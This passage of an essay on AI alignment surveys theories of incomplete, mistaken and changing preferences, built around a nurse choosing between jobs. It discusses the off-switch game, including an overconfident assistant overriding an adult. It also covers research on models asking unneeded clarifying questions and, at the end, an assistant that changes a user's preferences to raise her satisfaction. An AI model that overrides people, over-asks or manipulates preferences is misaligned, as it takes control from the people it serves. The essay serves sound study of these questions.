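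Other philosophers have worked out such rules in more detail. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, denies that rationality requires complete preferences and proposes a rule for choosing without them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proposes a rule for sequences of choices, under which a person compares whole plans instead of single trades. He wants the rule to guarantee that nobody can force her into a loss, and also that she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

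*Why not subagents* argues, on the other side, that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make advance commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley replies that this argument considers only systems that refuse any trade to an option that one of their utility functions ranks lower. Such an assistant would refuse to swap the hospital job for the clinic job, because the clinic ranks lower at a weight of 0.4. It would then miss the chance to swap the clinic job for the hospital job with a raise. An assistant that compared whole sequences of trades would make both swaps, because together they lead to a better job at every weight.

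Even if the sure-loss argument succeeded, it would show only that the nurse ought to have some ranking. It wouldn't show which one, so an assistant that supplied the missing ranking would still be choosing on her behalf.

Gaps also make it harder to choose between gambles. Suppose two agencies would each use the same coin toss to place her in the hospital or the clinic, but they would always send her to different jobs. One agency adds a $500 bonus. That agency seems the obvious choice, since both offer the same chance of each job. Yet however the coin lands, she would be comparing one job plus $500 with the other job, and she can't rank those. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should take the bonus. An assistant that followed this advice could help her choose between the agencies even though it couldn't help her choose between the jobs.

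### Systems that stay uncertain about what people want

Stuart Russell, one of the pioneers of inverse reinforcement learning, has proposed that AI systems should never be certain what people want. He and his colleagues express this idea as an assistance game. The person and the system share the goal of getting what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The system has to learn it from what she says and does while helping her.

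In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple assistance game to study whether a system would let someone switch it off. The system can act at once, drop the idea, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose the assistant is considering accepting the hospital job for the nurse while she is on shift. It assigns a 0.6 probability to this being worth +10 to her and 0.4 to it being worth −20, because she would lose the clinic job. Dropping the idea is worth 0.

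| What the assistant does | Average value to the nurse |
|---|---|
| Accepts without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Drops the idea | 0 |
| Lets her decide, and she is always right | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Lets her decide, and she is wrong 30% of the time | 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8 |
| Lets her decide, and she answers at random | 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = −1 |

If a person is reliable, it is best to let her decide, because she stops the assistant exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a system never loses by leaving the decision to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. A system that is sure of its goal has no incentive to let the person decide unless she is perfectly rational.

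The advantage shrinks as she makes more mistakes. With these numbers, deferring is better than dropping the idea only if she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. It also shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it were 95% sure that the job was right for her, accepting without asking would be worth 8.5, while deferring to someone who is wrong 30% of the time would be worth only 6.35. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident assistant would use the same calculation to override an adult.

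A fixed error rate is probably too pessimistic, since people are more careful when more is at stake. The researchers model a person whose mistakes become rarer as their consequences get worse. In one version of the model, she approves the action 73% of the time when it is worth +10 and 12% of the time when it is worth −20. Deferring to her is then worth about 3.4.

All these figures depend on the action having a definite value for the nurse. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) states explicitly that the human knows this value and the robot doesn't. If the nurse could discover her preference but hasn't, her judgment is unreliable, and the assistant should help her improve it. If she has a preferential gap, accepting the hospital job is neither better nor worse for her than not accepting it, and there is no correct number to put in the table. The assistant may still have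 good reason to let her decide, because it is her life, but that reason doesn't come from the off-switch game. In the game, the system defers only because it can learn about the action's value from her decision.

### A person who is still learning her own tastes

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person already knows what she wants. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the problem is how long to try different machines before settling on one. In the paper's version, the person learns what she likes by playing. The robot tries to help her win as much as possible, but it sees only which machines she plays, not what she wins.

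Of two people, the one who does better alone may do worse with help. For example, two nurses might each choose between two wards, without knowing at first that 80% of shifts go well on one and 40% on the other. The first nurse works five shifts on each ward, then stays permanently on whichever had more good shifts, tossing a coin if they tie. She picks the better ward about 91% of the time, so about 76% of her later shifts go well. The second nurse stays on a ward after a good shift and switches after a bad one. Because she leaves the better ward whenever she has a bad shift there, only 70% of her shifts go well in the long run.

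A scheduling assistant with a model of how each nurse chooses can't improve much on the first nurse's choice, because it has data only on the ward she settled on, not on how close the result was. The second nurse reveals how each shift went by staying or moving. After enough shifts, the assistant can identify the ward that suits her and keep her there, and close to 80% of her shifts go well. Chan and colleagues write that a person can do better by communicating her rewards to the robot.

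This is a good model of someone who could find out what she prefers. It suggests that an assistant shouldn't treat her early choices as settled preferences, and should encourage her to say how things went. But the model assumes that some ward already suits her, and that each shift goes well or badly for her by a fixed standard. Her experience may change that standard, and then it is unclear whether her earlier or later taste should count.

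### Assistants that ask clarifying questions

Recent work on AI assistants uses these ideas to decide when to ask the user a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats the conversation as an assistance game. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things the user might want and estimate how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant could act after hearing them. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

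Suppose the nurse choosing between two jobs has a true weight for free time, and the assistant assigns equal probability to every value from 0.4 to 0.7. Without asking, it would recommend the clinic, with an average score of 5.65. If she could tell it her weight, it would recommend the hospital nearly half the time, and the average would rise to about 6.04. The assistant should therefore ask if the effort of answering would lower her score by less than the gain of about 0.39 points. If the hospital's pay scored 16, the hospital would be the better choice at every weight, so asking would not improve the recommendation, however uncertain the assistant was about her weight.

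Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With some example users to learn from, it satisfied 56–59% of these preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions on these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less when users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, while the other methods asked more. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer clarifying questions when they had more time to think, apparently because they used the time to improve their answers.

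Other research finds that models ask when they don't need to. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines when a question is necessary. If one option is acceptable under every preference the user might have, the assistant should act. If each possible preference can be satisfied but no option suits them all, it should ask. If no option meets the user's requirements, more questions about preferences won't help, so it should suggest relaxing a requirement. For example, a group that can't find a flat within both its budget and its maximum commute has to raise one of those limits.

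GPT-6 Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 such tasks. But 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it could simply have acted, as were 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. The instructions caused part of the problem. On another set of tasks, the researchers paired cases that needed intervention with similar cases that didn't. When they spelled out what a response had to contain, the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right rose from 76.7% to 98.3%. So these errors don't show a fixed inability to tell when a question is needed.

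These tests are better evidence about users who have a preference than about users who don't. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, language models played users whose wants the researchers had specified. In the preference tasks that Li and colleagues built, the one missing comparison had two possible answers, so asking the user could always supply it. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the assistant consider whether the user would be happy with any valid option or has a specific intention that she failed to communicate. A nurse with a preferential gap fits neither description, because she wouldn't be happy for the assistant to pick a job at random and she has no specific choice in mind that she failed to communicate.

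### Deciding what to do next

The assistant should ask a question when the nurse probably has an answer and that answer could change what it does. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people respond to clarifying questions, chose its questions in much this way. It rated 54 candidates on whether each would elicit a meaningful preference that could affect the recommendation, and kept 18. Asking the nurse whether she could accept night shifts passes this test if the hospital is the only option that has them, but asking which uniform she prefers almost certainly doesn't.

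If she can't answer, the assistant can ask whether another $500 from the hospital would settle the matter. If it would, the jobs are close to equal for her, and further questions would help little. If even $5,000 wouldn't, she either has more to find out or can't rank them. The assistant should then ask what she would still like to know and help her find it. If she reads the clinic's rota, visits the hospital ward and chooses the clinic, she probably had a preference to discover.

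Sometimes it is better to try something she can undo. Suppose the assistant could accept the hospital job provisionally, so that a mistake would lose her 2 instead of 20. Accepting without asking would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 on average, more than the 3.96 from deferring to someone who is wrong 30% of the time. This assumes that she can withdraw while losing only 2, and that she has authorised the assistant to accept jobs for her. For most people, a trial shift or a later deadline would be safer. Reversible steps are most useful when she will learn something from them, so an extra week would help little if she had nothing left to find out.

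If she has the relevant facts and has had time to think, but her answers still depend on how the assistant asks, more questions can't help and the assistant should offer options instead. It can leave out the care-home job, which ranks below the hospital job at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7, and explain what she would gain and lose with each of the others. Before she chooses, it should tell her that it has found no ranking in what she has said, so that she doesn't mistake its suggestion for a preference she already had.

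If she takes the clinic job, the assistant should record the hospital offer she turned down. Otherwise, next spring it might find her a hospital job that pays $500 less than that offer, see that she doesn't prefer the clinic to it, and help her apply.

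## Correcting preferences for ignorance and error

Suppose the nurse favours the hospital only because she misread its salary. The assistant should tell her the right figure, and hardly anyone would call that interference. Even critics of correcting people's preferences accept cases like this. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives the example of energy companies that sell the same product under different tariffs. When tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is reasonable to call that a mistake, because people would rather pay less for the same energy.

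The assistant can look up a salary. Correcting the nurse's beliefs about what each job would be like will be harder, and working out what she would want if all her beliefs were right will be harder still.

### Mispredicted feelings

An affective forecast is a prediction of how an outcome will feel. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the five years after a decision on tenure, a permanent post. On a scale from 1 to 7, they predicted about 5.9 if they got it and 3.4 if they didn't. Former assistant professors who had received their decision within the past five years rated their actual happiness at about 5.2 if they had got tenure and 4.7 if they hadn't. The predicted gap was 2.5 points, but the actual gap was 0.5 and could easily be due to chance. Gilbert argues that people forget how good they are at coming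 to terms with bad news.

The predictions and the ratings came from different people, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Linda Levine and colleagues raised a more general criticism in 2012. People asked how happy they will be after an event tend to predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask them how happy they are in general, when they are thinking about other things. In Levine's studies of an election and an exam grade, people predicted fairly accurately how strongly they would feel about the result. They overestimated only when the later question didn't mention the result. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that the bias also appears in studies without this flaw.

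The nurse could go wrong in either way. When she imagines life at the clinic, she will picture the clinic, although she will spend most of her week on other things. Asking someone who already works there may help. In 2009 Gilbert and other colleagues found that women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately from one stranger's rating of a date with the same man than from his profile and photograph. A better forecast of how she will feel doesn't settle the nurse's choice, though, because she may also care about being useful or about her parents.

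### What people would want with full information

Some philosophers and economists have tried to define what a person would want without any such errors. Their accounts differ in what they add to or remove from the person.

In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. This definition removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, sloppy thinking or passing panic. When he added up preferences across society, he also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. That exclusion is a moral decision, since a sadist may have all his facts right.

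Richard Brandt's 1979 test is closer to therapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information available to her, without anyone praising or blaming what she wants. Brandt calls the desires that survive this process rational and those that fade irrational. Suppose the nurse wants the hospital because a teacher once sneered at small clinics. If she thinks often enough about how little that teacher knew, the desire may fade. Harsanyi would give her the facts, while Brandt also requires her to dwell on them. But Brandt accepted that some desires are too deeply rooted for any amount of dwelling to shift, and his test counts those as rational.

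Peter Railton pointed out in 1986 that an informed person may not want what an uninformed person needs. A nurse who knew everything about the clinic would not want to read its rota, but the real nurse has good reason to read it. Railton therefore treated the informed self as an adviser. On his account, what is good for the nurse is whatever a fully informed version of her, free of errors in reasoning, would want her to want if that version were about to take her place. This adviser can recommend a cautious plan because she knows that the real nurse is short-tempered or forgetful.

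### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious account of this kind in AI safety is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which proposes what a very powerful AI system should aim at. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's word for what Fred would decide if he knew where the diamond was.

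The full formula refers to what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Each clause is a different correction.

- Knowing more tells Fred about the box.
- Thinking faster lets him find solutions that he would have reached with another week's thought.
- The clause about being the people we wished we were removes desires that he rejects in himself. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. His volition therefore leaves the murder out.
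- A further clause, about having "grown up farther together", has the system work out how people would develop in each other's company, because nobody forms values alone.

The system would then act where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky expects the result to be uncertain even for one person, and he names three kinds of uncertainty. Spread means that the extrapolation could come out in several ways, as when reflection could lead the nurse to either job. Muddle is inconsistency, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't, or when the nurse would regret either choice. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

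These measures limit what the system may do. The system needs less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist. When spread and muddle are too great, a young system should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. He sets a stricter limit for people, who have a habit of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". Someone helping a friend should stop when the friend would no longer readily agree.

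The paper describes a goal more than a method. It says the system works out Fred's volition from knowledge of his brain by doing "something complicated". Yudkowsky wrote that deciding what goal such a system should have was not the hardest part of the problem, and he expected the details to change within weeks.

### Whether the informed person is still the same person

Earlier objections to Brandt and Railton apply here too. David Velleman argued in 1988 that no single way of presenting a fact is the vivid one. The nurse can learn about night shifts from a table of sickness rates, a colleague's story or a photograph of the ward at 5 a.m. All three may be accurate yet move her differently, so "fully and vividly informed" doesn't describe one state of mind.

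In 1994 David Sobel asked how anyone could know what very different lives are like. Someone might live an Amish life with no idea what the outside world offers, and an adviser who already knows that world can't learn what such a life is like by trying it. She could live each life in turn and forget it before the next, then get all the memories back at once. But she would judge every life by tastes and standards that belong to only some of them, and Sobel doubts that one mind could remember all the lives together and compare them fairly. She might even regard the real person's life as we would regard our own after a severe brain injury, and conclude that it was not worth living.

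In 1995, Connie Rosati drew the related conclusion that someone who had absorbed so much would have a different personality, so it is unclear why the nurse should take that person's advice. Rosati later suggested that the adviser's view counts only if the nurse would care what such a person recommended when thinking under ordinary good conditions. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises the same point against Yudkowsky's proposal by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to be chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a simulation will eventually die out. The hunter-gatherer might come to share that interest after enough education, but it would be odd to say that he wants an answer now.

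Sobel's objection is strongest against a complete ranking of every life a person could lead. The nurse only has to compare two jobs, and a week of trial shifts would teach her a good deal about both without turning her into someone else.

### Two orders of reflection

The order of small experiences can still change the answer. In the earlier example, the hospital job scored 10 for pay and 2 for free time, and the clinic job scored 4 and 7. The clinic had the higher total if free time got more than about 0.55 of the weight. Suppose the nurse starts by giving free time a weight of exactly 0.55 and plans two experiences before deciding. A week on the hospital ward would move that weight halfway from its current value to 0.4, and a week with her parents would move it halfway to 0.7.

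| Order | Weight after the first week | Weight after the second week | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, then parents | 0.475 | 0.5875 | Clinic 5.76, hospital 5.30 |
| Parents, then ward | 0.625 | 0.5125 | Hospital 5.90, clinic 5.54 |

In both cases she ends up with the same information and has made no error of fact or logic. More reflection wouldn't help. If she kept alternating between her parents and the ward, her weight would approach 0.6 when each round ended with her parents and 0.5 when it ended on the ward, so she would still prefer the clinic in the first case and the hospital in the second.

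The numbers are invented, and a real person might reach the same answer in either order. If she doesn't, somebody has to choose a procedure. Giving both weeks equal influence produces a weight of 0.55, which puts the clinic barely ahead. One could also give more influence to the later week, because she understood more by then, or to the ward, because she knew less about it beforehand. These procedures are all sensible, but they give different answers. We can't test them as scientists test methods, on cases where the right answer is already known, because here the procedure is supposed to define the right answer.

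Letting the nurse choose the procedure respects her, but she may be as unsure about how to reflect as she is about the jobs. If she does have a view, it is one more preference that could be mistaken, and the procedure she chooses will be used to judge all her others. She might reasonably drop a method of reflection after learning that it would lead her to give up something she loves.

Letting the nurse's corrected self choose how the correction should finish is circular. Whether she ended with her parents or on the ward, she will think that was the right way to finish. Her approval is weak evidence that the process was sound, since people who join a cult often approve of the process that converted them.

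Even given these results, some answers are worse than others. In the example, the care-home job scores below the hospital job at every weight, so it never becomes the nurse's best option, however she reflects.

### Choices that depend on the frame

Economists have a more cautious approach, which starts from choices and doesn't try to imagine an improved person. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the options are presented. If the choice between x and y varies with the wording, the rule doesn't rank them.

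The nurse picks the hospital job when the assistant asks about her career and the clinic job when it asks what she would regret. Because she sometimes chooses each over the other, the rule ranks neither higher. Suppose the career question came with a summary that understated the clinic's pay. The assistant then has a good reason to discard her answer to that question. In her remaining choices, she never picks the hospital when the clinic is available, so the rule ranks the clinic higher. If both summaries had been accurate, the assistant would not have had this reason to discard her answer, and the jobs would have stayed unranked.

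The rule can also break a circle. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes three flats.

- Flat C is small, with a medium commute, and close to nature.
- Flat D is medium-sized, with a short commute, and far from nature.
- Flat E is large, with a long commute, and a medium distance from nature.

Someone who prefers whichever flat wins on more of these points takes D over C, E over D, and C over E. Suppose she takes E when all three are available. She never takes C when D is available, or D when E is, so the rule ranks E above D and D above C. It doesn't rank C against E, because she takes C when only those two are available but E when all three are, so there is no longer a circle. Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions the rule never produces a circle, and that no other criterion ranks more options without overruling some choice.

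A planner who wants more rankings has to discard some frames, and the rule doesn't specify which ones. In the easy cases, the person plainly missed a fact. An American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus has not revealed a preference for being hit. Other cases are less clear. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that preferences contain no information about which conditions are irrelevant to a choice, or about what counts as full information. Somebody has to judge what matters. The assistant does this when it rejects an answer based on understated pay but accepts one influenced by thinking about regret.

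### Whether there is a consistent person inside

Infante and colleagues have a deeper objection to correcting inconsistent choices. Many behavioural economists treat such choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen otherwise. In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe these mistakes as decisions that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists study the psychology of the shell but simply assume that the agent inside has consistent preferences.

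Their best example is a coffee mug. In an experiment from 1990, some students received a mug and said what they would sell it for, while others chose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. It seems irrational to value a mug twice as highly just because you've been told it's already yours. But even someone with perfect attention and unlimited intelligence couldn't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Energy bills are different because they can be ranked by price, without relying on anyone's judgement.

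In another study, workers ordered a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy one if they ordered in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. The time of ordering is irrelevant to what they will enjoy in a week, but it isn't an error to want either a Mars bar or an apple.

One reply is that correcting preferences doesn't require an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, or how a person reasons, from structural rationality, or whether her attitudes fit together. An auditor can point out that a company's accounts don't balance without believing that a correct set already exists. Similarly, an assistant can ask which coherent preferences would fit the nurse's attitudes without claiming that she already has them.

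Thoma agrees that corrected preferences can be the ones a person ought to have, given her wants and commitments, even if she doesn't already have them. But she argues that even if economists' standard theory of rationality is right, their project of correcting preferences often fails. Even if the nurse ought to make her preferences precise, there may be no single precise ranking she ought to adopt, just as a duty to give to charity needn't specify which charity. The flat-hunter can remove the circle in her preferences by reversing any one of three comparisons, and her wants may not favour reversing one over another. Until she decides, it may be indeterminate what serves her interests by her own standards. Thoma calls the inference from "she should have precise preferences" to "we can measure her preferences precisely" the precision fallacy. Her argument doesn't affect cases where someone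 has misjudged her own clear interests.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids both problems because it can leave options unranked. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the rule for respecting choices directly, without assumptions about hidden objectives that may be impossible to verify. In the mug example, the rule implies only that a student who behaved in both ways prefers the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug. An assistant could use that range, but it wouldn't help if somebody offered her $5 for the mug.

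### Preferences adapted to circumstances

Some preferences look faulty even though they don't come from missing facts, poor reasoning or irrelevant frames. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation and distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. The fox doesn't notice his wants changing, and he would feel no frustration that might alert anyone to a problem.

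Amartya Sen was concerned with people whose whole lives had been restricted. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after the great famine in Bengal, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Widows were among the most deprived people in that society, so they were very unlikely to be so much healthier. A planner who relied on these answers would have sent the doctors to the men. A medical examination could have corrected these reports about health. But Sen also worried that people in lasting hardship may stop wanting relief, which an examination doesn't correct.

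Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) has an example of each kind. In a dry area of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without reliable clean water didn't think their conditions were unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. They then complained a great deal. Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, knew that men there earned more for lighter work and moved up to better jobs, but she didn't protest because she took this to be how things were. It is hard to name a fact she was missing. Nussbaum therefore judges such cases by a list of things every person should be able to do and be, not only by the person's own preferences.

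In 2009, Donald Bruckner defended many adaptive preferences. Everyone's wants adjust to what is possible, and life would be miserable if they didn't. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming hasn't made a mistake, and a friend who kept reminding her of marathons wouldn't be helping her. Bruckner proposed that an adaptive preference is worth pursuing if the person endorses it on reflection. This test gives the right answer for the swimmer but is less reassuring for Jayamma, because the standards she would use when reflecting may have adapted along with her wants.

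An assistant can sometimes learn more about what a person wants by changing her options than by giving her facts. Suppose the nurse says she has lost interest in a specialist course, which she could never have afforded, and the assistant finds a bursary that would cover it. If she applies the same evening, the cost had probably put her off. If she still isn't interested, she may have found something she likes better, or she may have ruled the course out for so long that one offer can't revive her interest. The assistant can't tell which from her response to the bursary, and it would be wrong to insist that she really wants the course.

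### Building one ranking from many small preferences

Armstrong's 2019 scheme for combining a person's preferences constructs a utility function from smaller pieces rather than looking for a true self. He says plainly that the function is built rather than discovered. The scheme is perhaps the most detailed attempt to say what an AI system would have to do.

The pieces are partial preferences. Each one compares situations in the person's mental picture of the world that differ in only one way. The nurse might think, for example, she would rather live near her parents than far from them. Because these comparisons are in her head, the scheme isn't limited to her behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be insufficient. She will have few of them in mind at any moment, so the system works out how she would respond to short hypothetical questions. It avoids long descriptions because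 they could create the preference they were meant to find.

The system next groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations with machine learning, weights them by how strongly she holds them, and adds them up. Preferences about her own preferences can raise or lower the weights. Suppose money has a weight of 5 in favour of the hospital and closeness to her parents has a weight of 4 in favour of the clinic. She also wishes she cared less about money. If that wish reduces the weight for money by 30%, to 3.5, the clinic wins. If it reduces the weight by only 10%, to 4.5, the hospital wins.

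The scheme leaves many choices to its designer, including how much such wishes count. She must decide how long a period counts as "now", because a short one picks up passing moods and a long one gives others more time to influence the person. She must also decide how far to discount answers about strange situations, such as what we would owe to conscious plants. She may add up preferences about who the person wants to be in the same way as preferences about the world, or protect them so that gains elsewhere can't easily outweigh them. Counting these mental comparisons as preferences is also a choice. Armstrong lets the person's own views about how to combine preferences settle some of these choices, but the designer has to provide the method for combining those views.

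The scheme corrects less than Yudkowsky's proposal. It removes preferences that depend on false beliefs, but a cruel person's utility function would still contain cruel preferences. It would also have to deal with people who reject a machine's account of what they really want simply because it comes from a machine. Armstrong hoped that different reasonable designs would avoid disaster even if they differed in the details, and he thought there was at least a 10% chance that his approach could lead to safe AI. Nobody has built the full scheme, so this hope remains untested.

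### Corrections that don't depend on a final answer

An assistant can do a lot without completing any of these projects. Corrections tend to work when they rely on something people already plainly want. For example, when Tversky and Kahneman added up the gambles in each pair, everyone chose the better pair.

The assistant can correct the nurse's mistake about the salary, work out her travel costs and put her in touch with people who do each job. It can check each correction by asking whether she accepts it, as Yudkowsky recommends for human helpers. If she hears about the clinic's pension and says it changes nothing, the assistant should believe her, unless she has misunderstood how pensions work.

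When several ways of correcting her preferences seem reasonable, the assistant can compare their results. If all of them rank one job last, as with the care home, it can tell her so with some confidence. If most of them include serious regret about moving away, it is worth warning her, even if they disagree about which job is best. A warning needs less certainty than a recommendation because she can listen to it and still go. But if she would choose the clinic after reflecting in one order and the hospital after reflecting in the other, the assistant shouldn't pick an order and present the result as what she really wants. It can tell her that a week with her parents and a week on the ward would probably lead her to favor different jobs, and let her decide how much weight to give each.

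## Deciding which preferences count when they change

Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise to refuse if he changes his mind. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Persons and Promises* (2016), he asks her to regard a husband without these ideals as a "corrupted later self". When he inherits, he wants to keep the land and tells her that he releases her from the promise. She thinks the man she promised no longer exists, so nobody can release her. *Parfit and the Russians* discusses the case as a problem about promising.

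Both of his preferences are clear, so asking him again or watching what he does won't help his wife decide between them. The older man can say that he is the one who will have to live without the land, and that he may have learned something since he signed. He can also use her own argument against her by saying that if the young man was someone else, he gave away an inheritance that wasn't his. But the young man foresaw this change and asked for protection against it. The promise would have been useless if he could cancel it just by changing.

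Parfit also noticed that some preferences are conditional on the person still having them later. A girl who wants to be a train driver usually wants this only if she still wants it when she grows up, so nobody wrongs her by letting her change her mind and become an accountant. The Russian's wish has no such condition. It could help for an assistant to ask which kind of preference a user has, but an unconditional wish doesn't automatically override a later one. Someone who wished unconditionally at 20 never to leave her home town could reasonably ignore that wish at 50.

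### Experiences that change what a person values

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that through some experiences, people learn things they couldn't have learned in any other way and come to care about different things. Her best-known example is having a first child. Under standard decision theory, a woman deciding whether to have one should estimate how good each outcome would be for her and choose the option that is best on average. Paul thinks this fails because the woman can't know beforehand what being this child's mother will be like, so she can't estimate how good it will be. Motherhood may also change her values, so even if she could predict her life as a mother perfectly, she wouldn't know whether to judge it by the values she has now or the ones she would have later. Asking other mothers doesn't settle this, because motherhood has already changed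 them.

Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience in order to discover who they will become. Critics reply that a woman deciding whether to have a child has more information than Paul allows. She can look at surveys of parents' happiness, and much of what matters to her, such as having a family around her in old age, doesn't depend on how motherhood feels. These points address her ignorance more than her changing values. Suppose surveys showed that most parents are glad they had children and most childless people are glad they didn't. She would learn that she will probably approve of either choice, but that wouldn't give her a reason to make one rather than the other.

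### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew defends the view that such choices can be rational. He has the person give a weight to each of her past, present and future selves, then choose the option with the highest weighted average of their values. Suppose the nurse's selves value her two job offers like this, with a sick father in the picture three years from now:

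| Job | Past self | Present self | Self in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Clinic | 7 | 6 | 9 |

If her past self gets 10% of the weight and the other two share the rest, the method favors the clinic once her future self gets more than 20%. Using the method therefore requires a reason for choosing one set of weights over another. One idea, which goes back to Parfit, is to care more about selves who have more in common with you now. But that gives the least weight to the self who has changed most, and she may be the one who has to live with the decision.

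The averages also assume that an 8 today means the same as an 8 in three years, but utility numbers can't be compared between a person's present and future selves, just as they can't be compared between people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Pettigrew's framework as a significant step forward but adds two objections. If people reassess the weights at every decision, their plans can become inconsistent. For example, a nurse who always gives her present self 80% of the weight would sign a five-year contract with the hospital today and want to break it in year three. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the values. If the nurse's 8 for the hospital already reflects some concern for her later self, the average counts that concern twice. The paper also notes that Paul herself did not find Pettigrew's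 framework convincing.

### How far people expect to change

The nurse has to predict what her future self will want in order to give that self a vote. Preferences can shift within days, as some participants' did in the kidney study, but people seem to expect little change even over a decade. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. Across the age range, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. In one study, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

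Perhaps people exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers checked this for personality, using a survey that had tested the same adults about ten years apart, and concluded that people did predict too little change. That check didn't cover values or tastes.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, that people may seem to expect no change when they just don't know which way they will change. If someone is equally likely to become two points more adventurous or two points less, her best single guess is her present score, even though she is certain to change. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, because someone who knew that her tastes might change in any direction should offer less for a band she likes now. But those prices were hypothetical and came from different people thinking of different bands. Before the nurse commits to ten years at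 the hospital, an assistant can ask how much her priorities have changed since she qualified, but it shouldn't assume that she is wrong about her future.

### When a system can change the person it serves

So far, the person's preferences have changed because of events in her life. An AI assistant that talks to her every day can also cause some of the changes. If its developers measure success by her satisfaction, it can succeed either by meeting her existing preferences or by changing them to fit what it provides.

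Carroll and colleagues built a model of this, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- **States** describe the situation outside the person.
- **Cognitive states**, written θ, cover everything within her that affects how she rates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- **Actions** are what the system can do.
- **A transition rule** gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
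- **Reward functions**, one for each θ, give her rating of any action in any situation.

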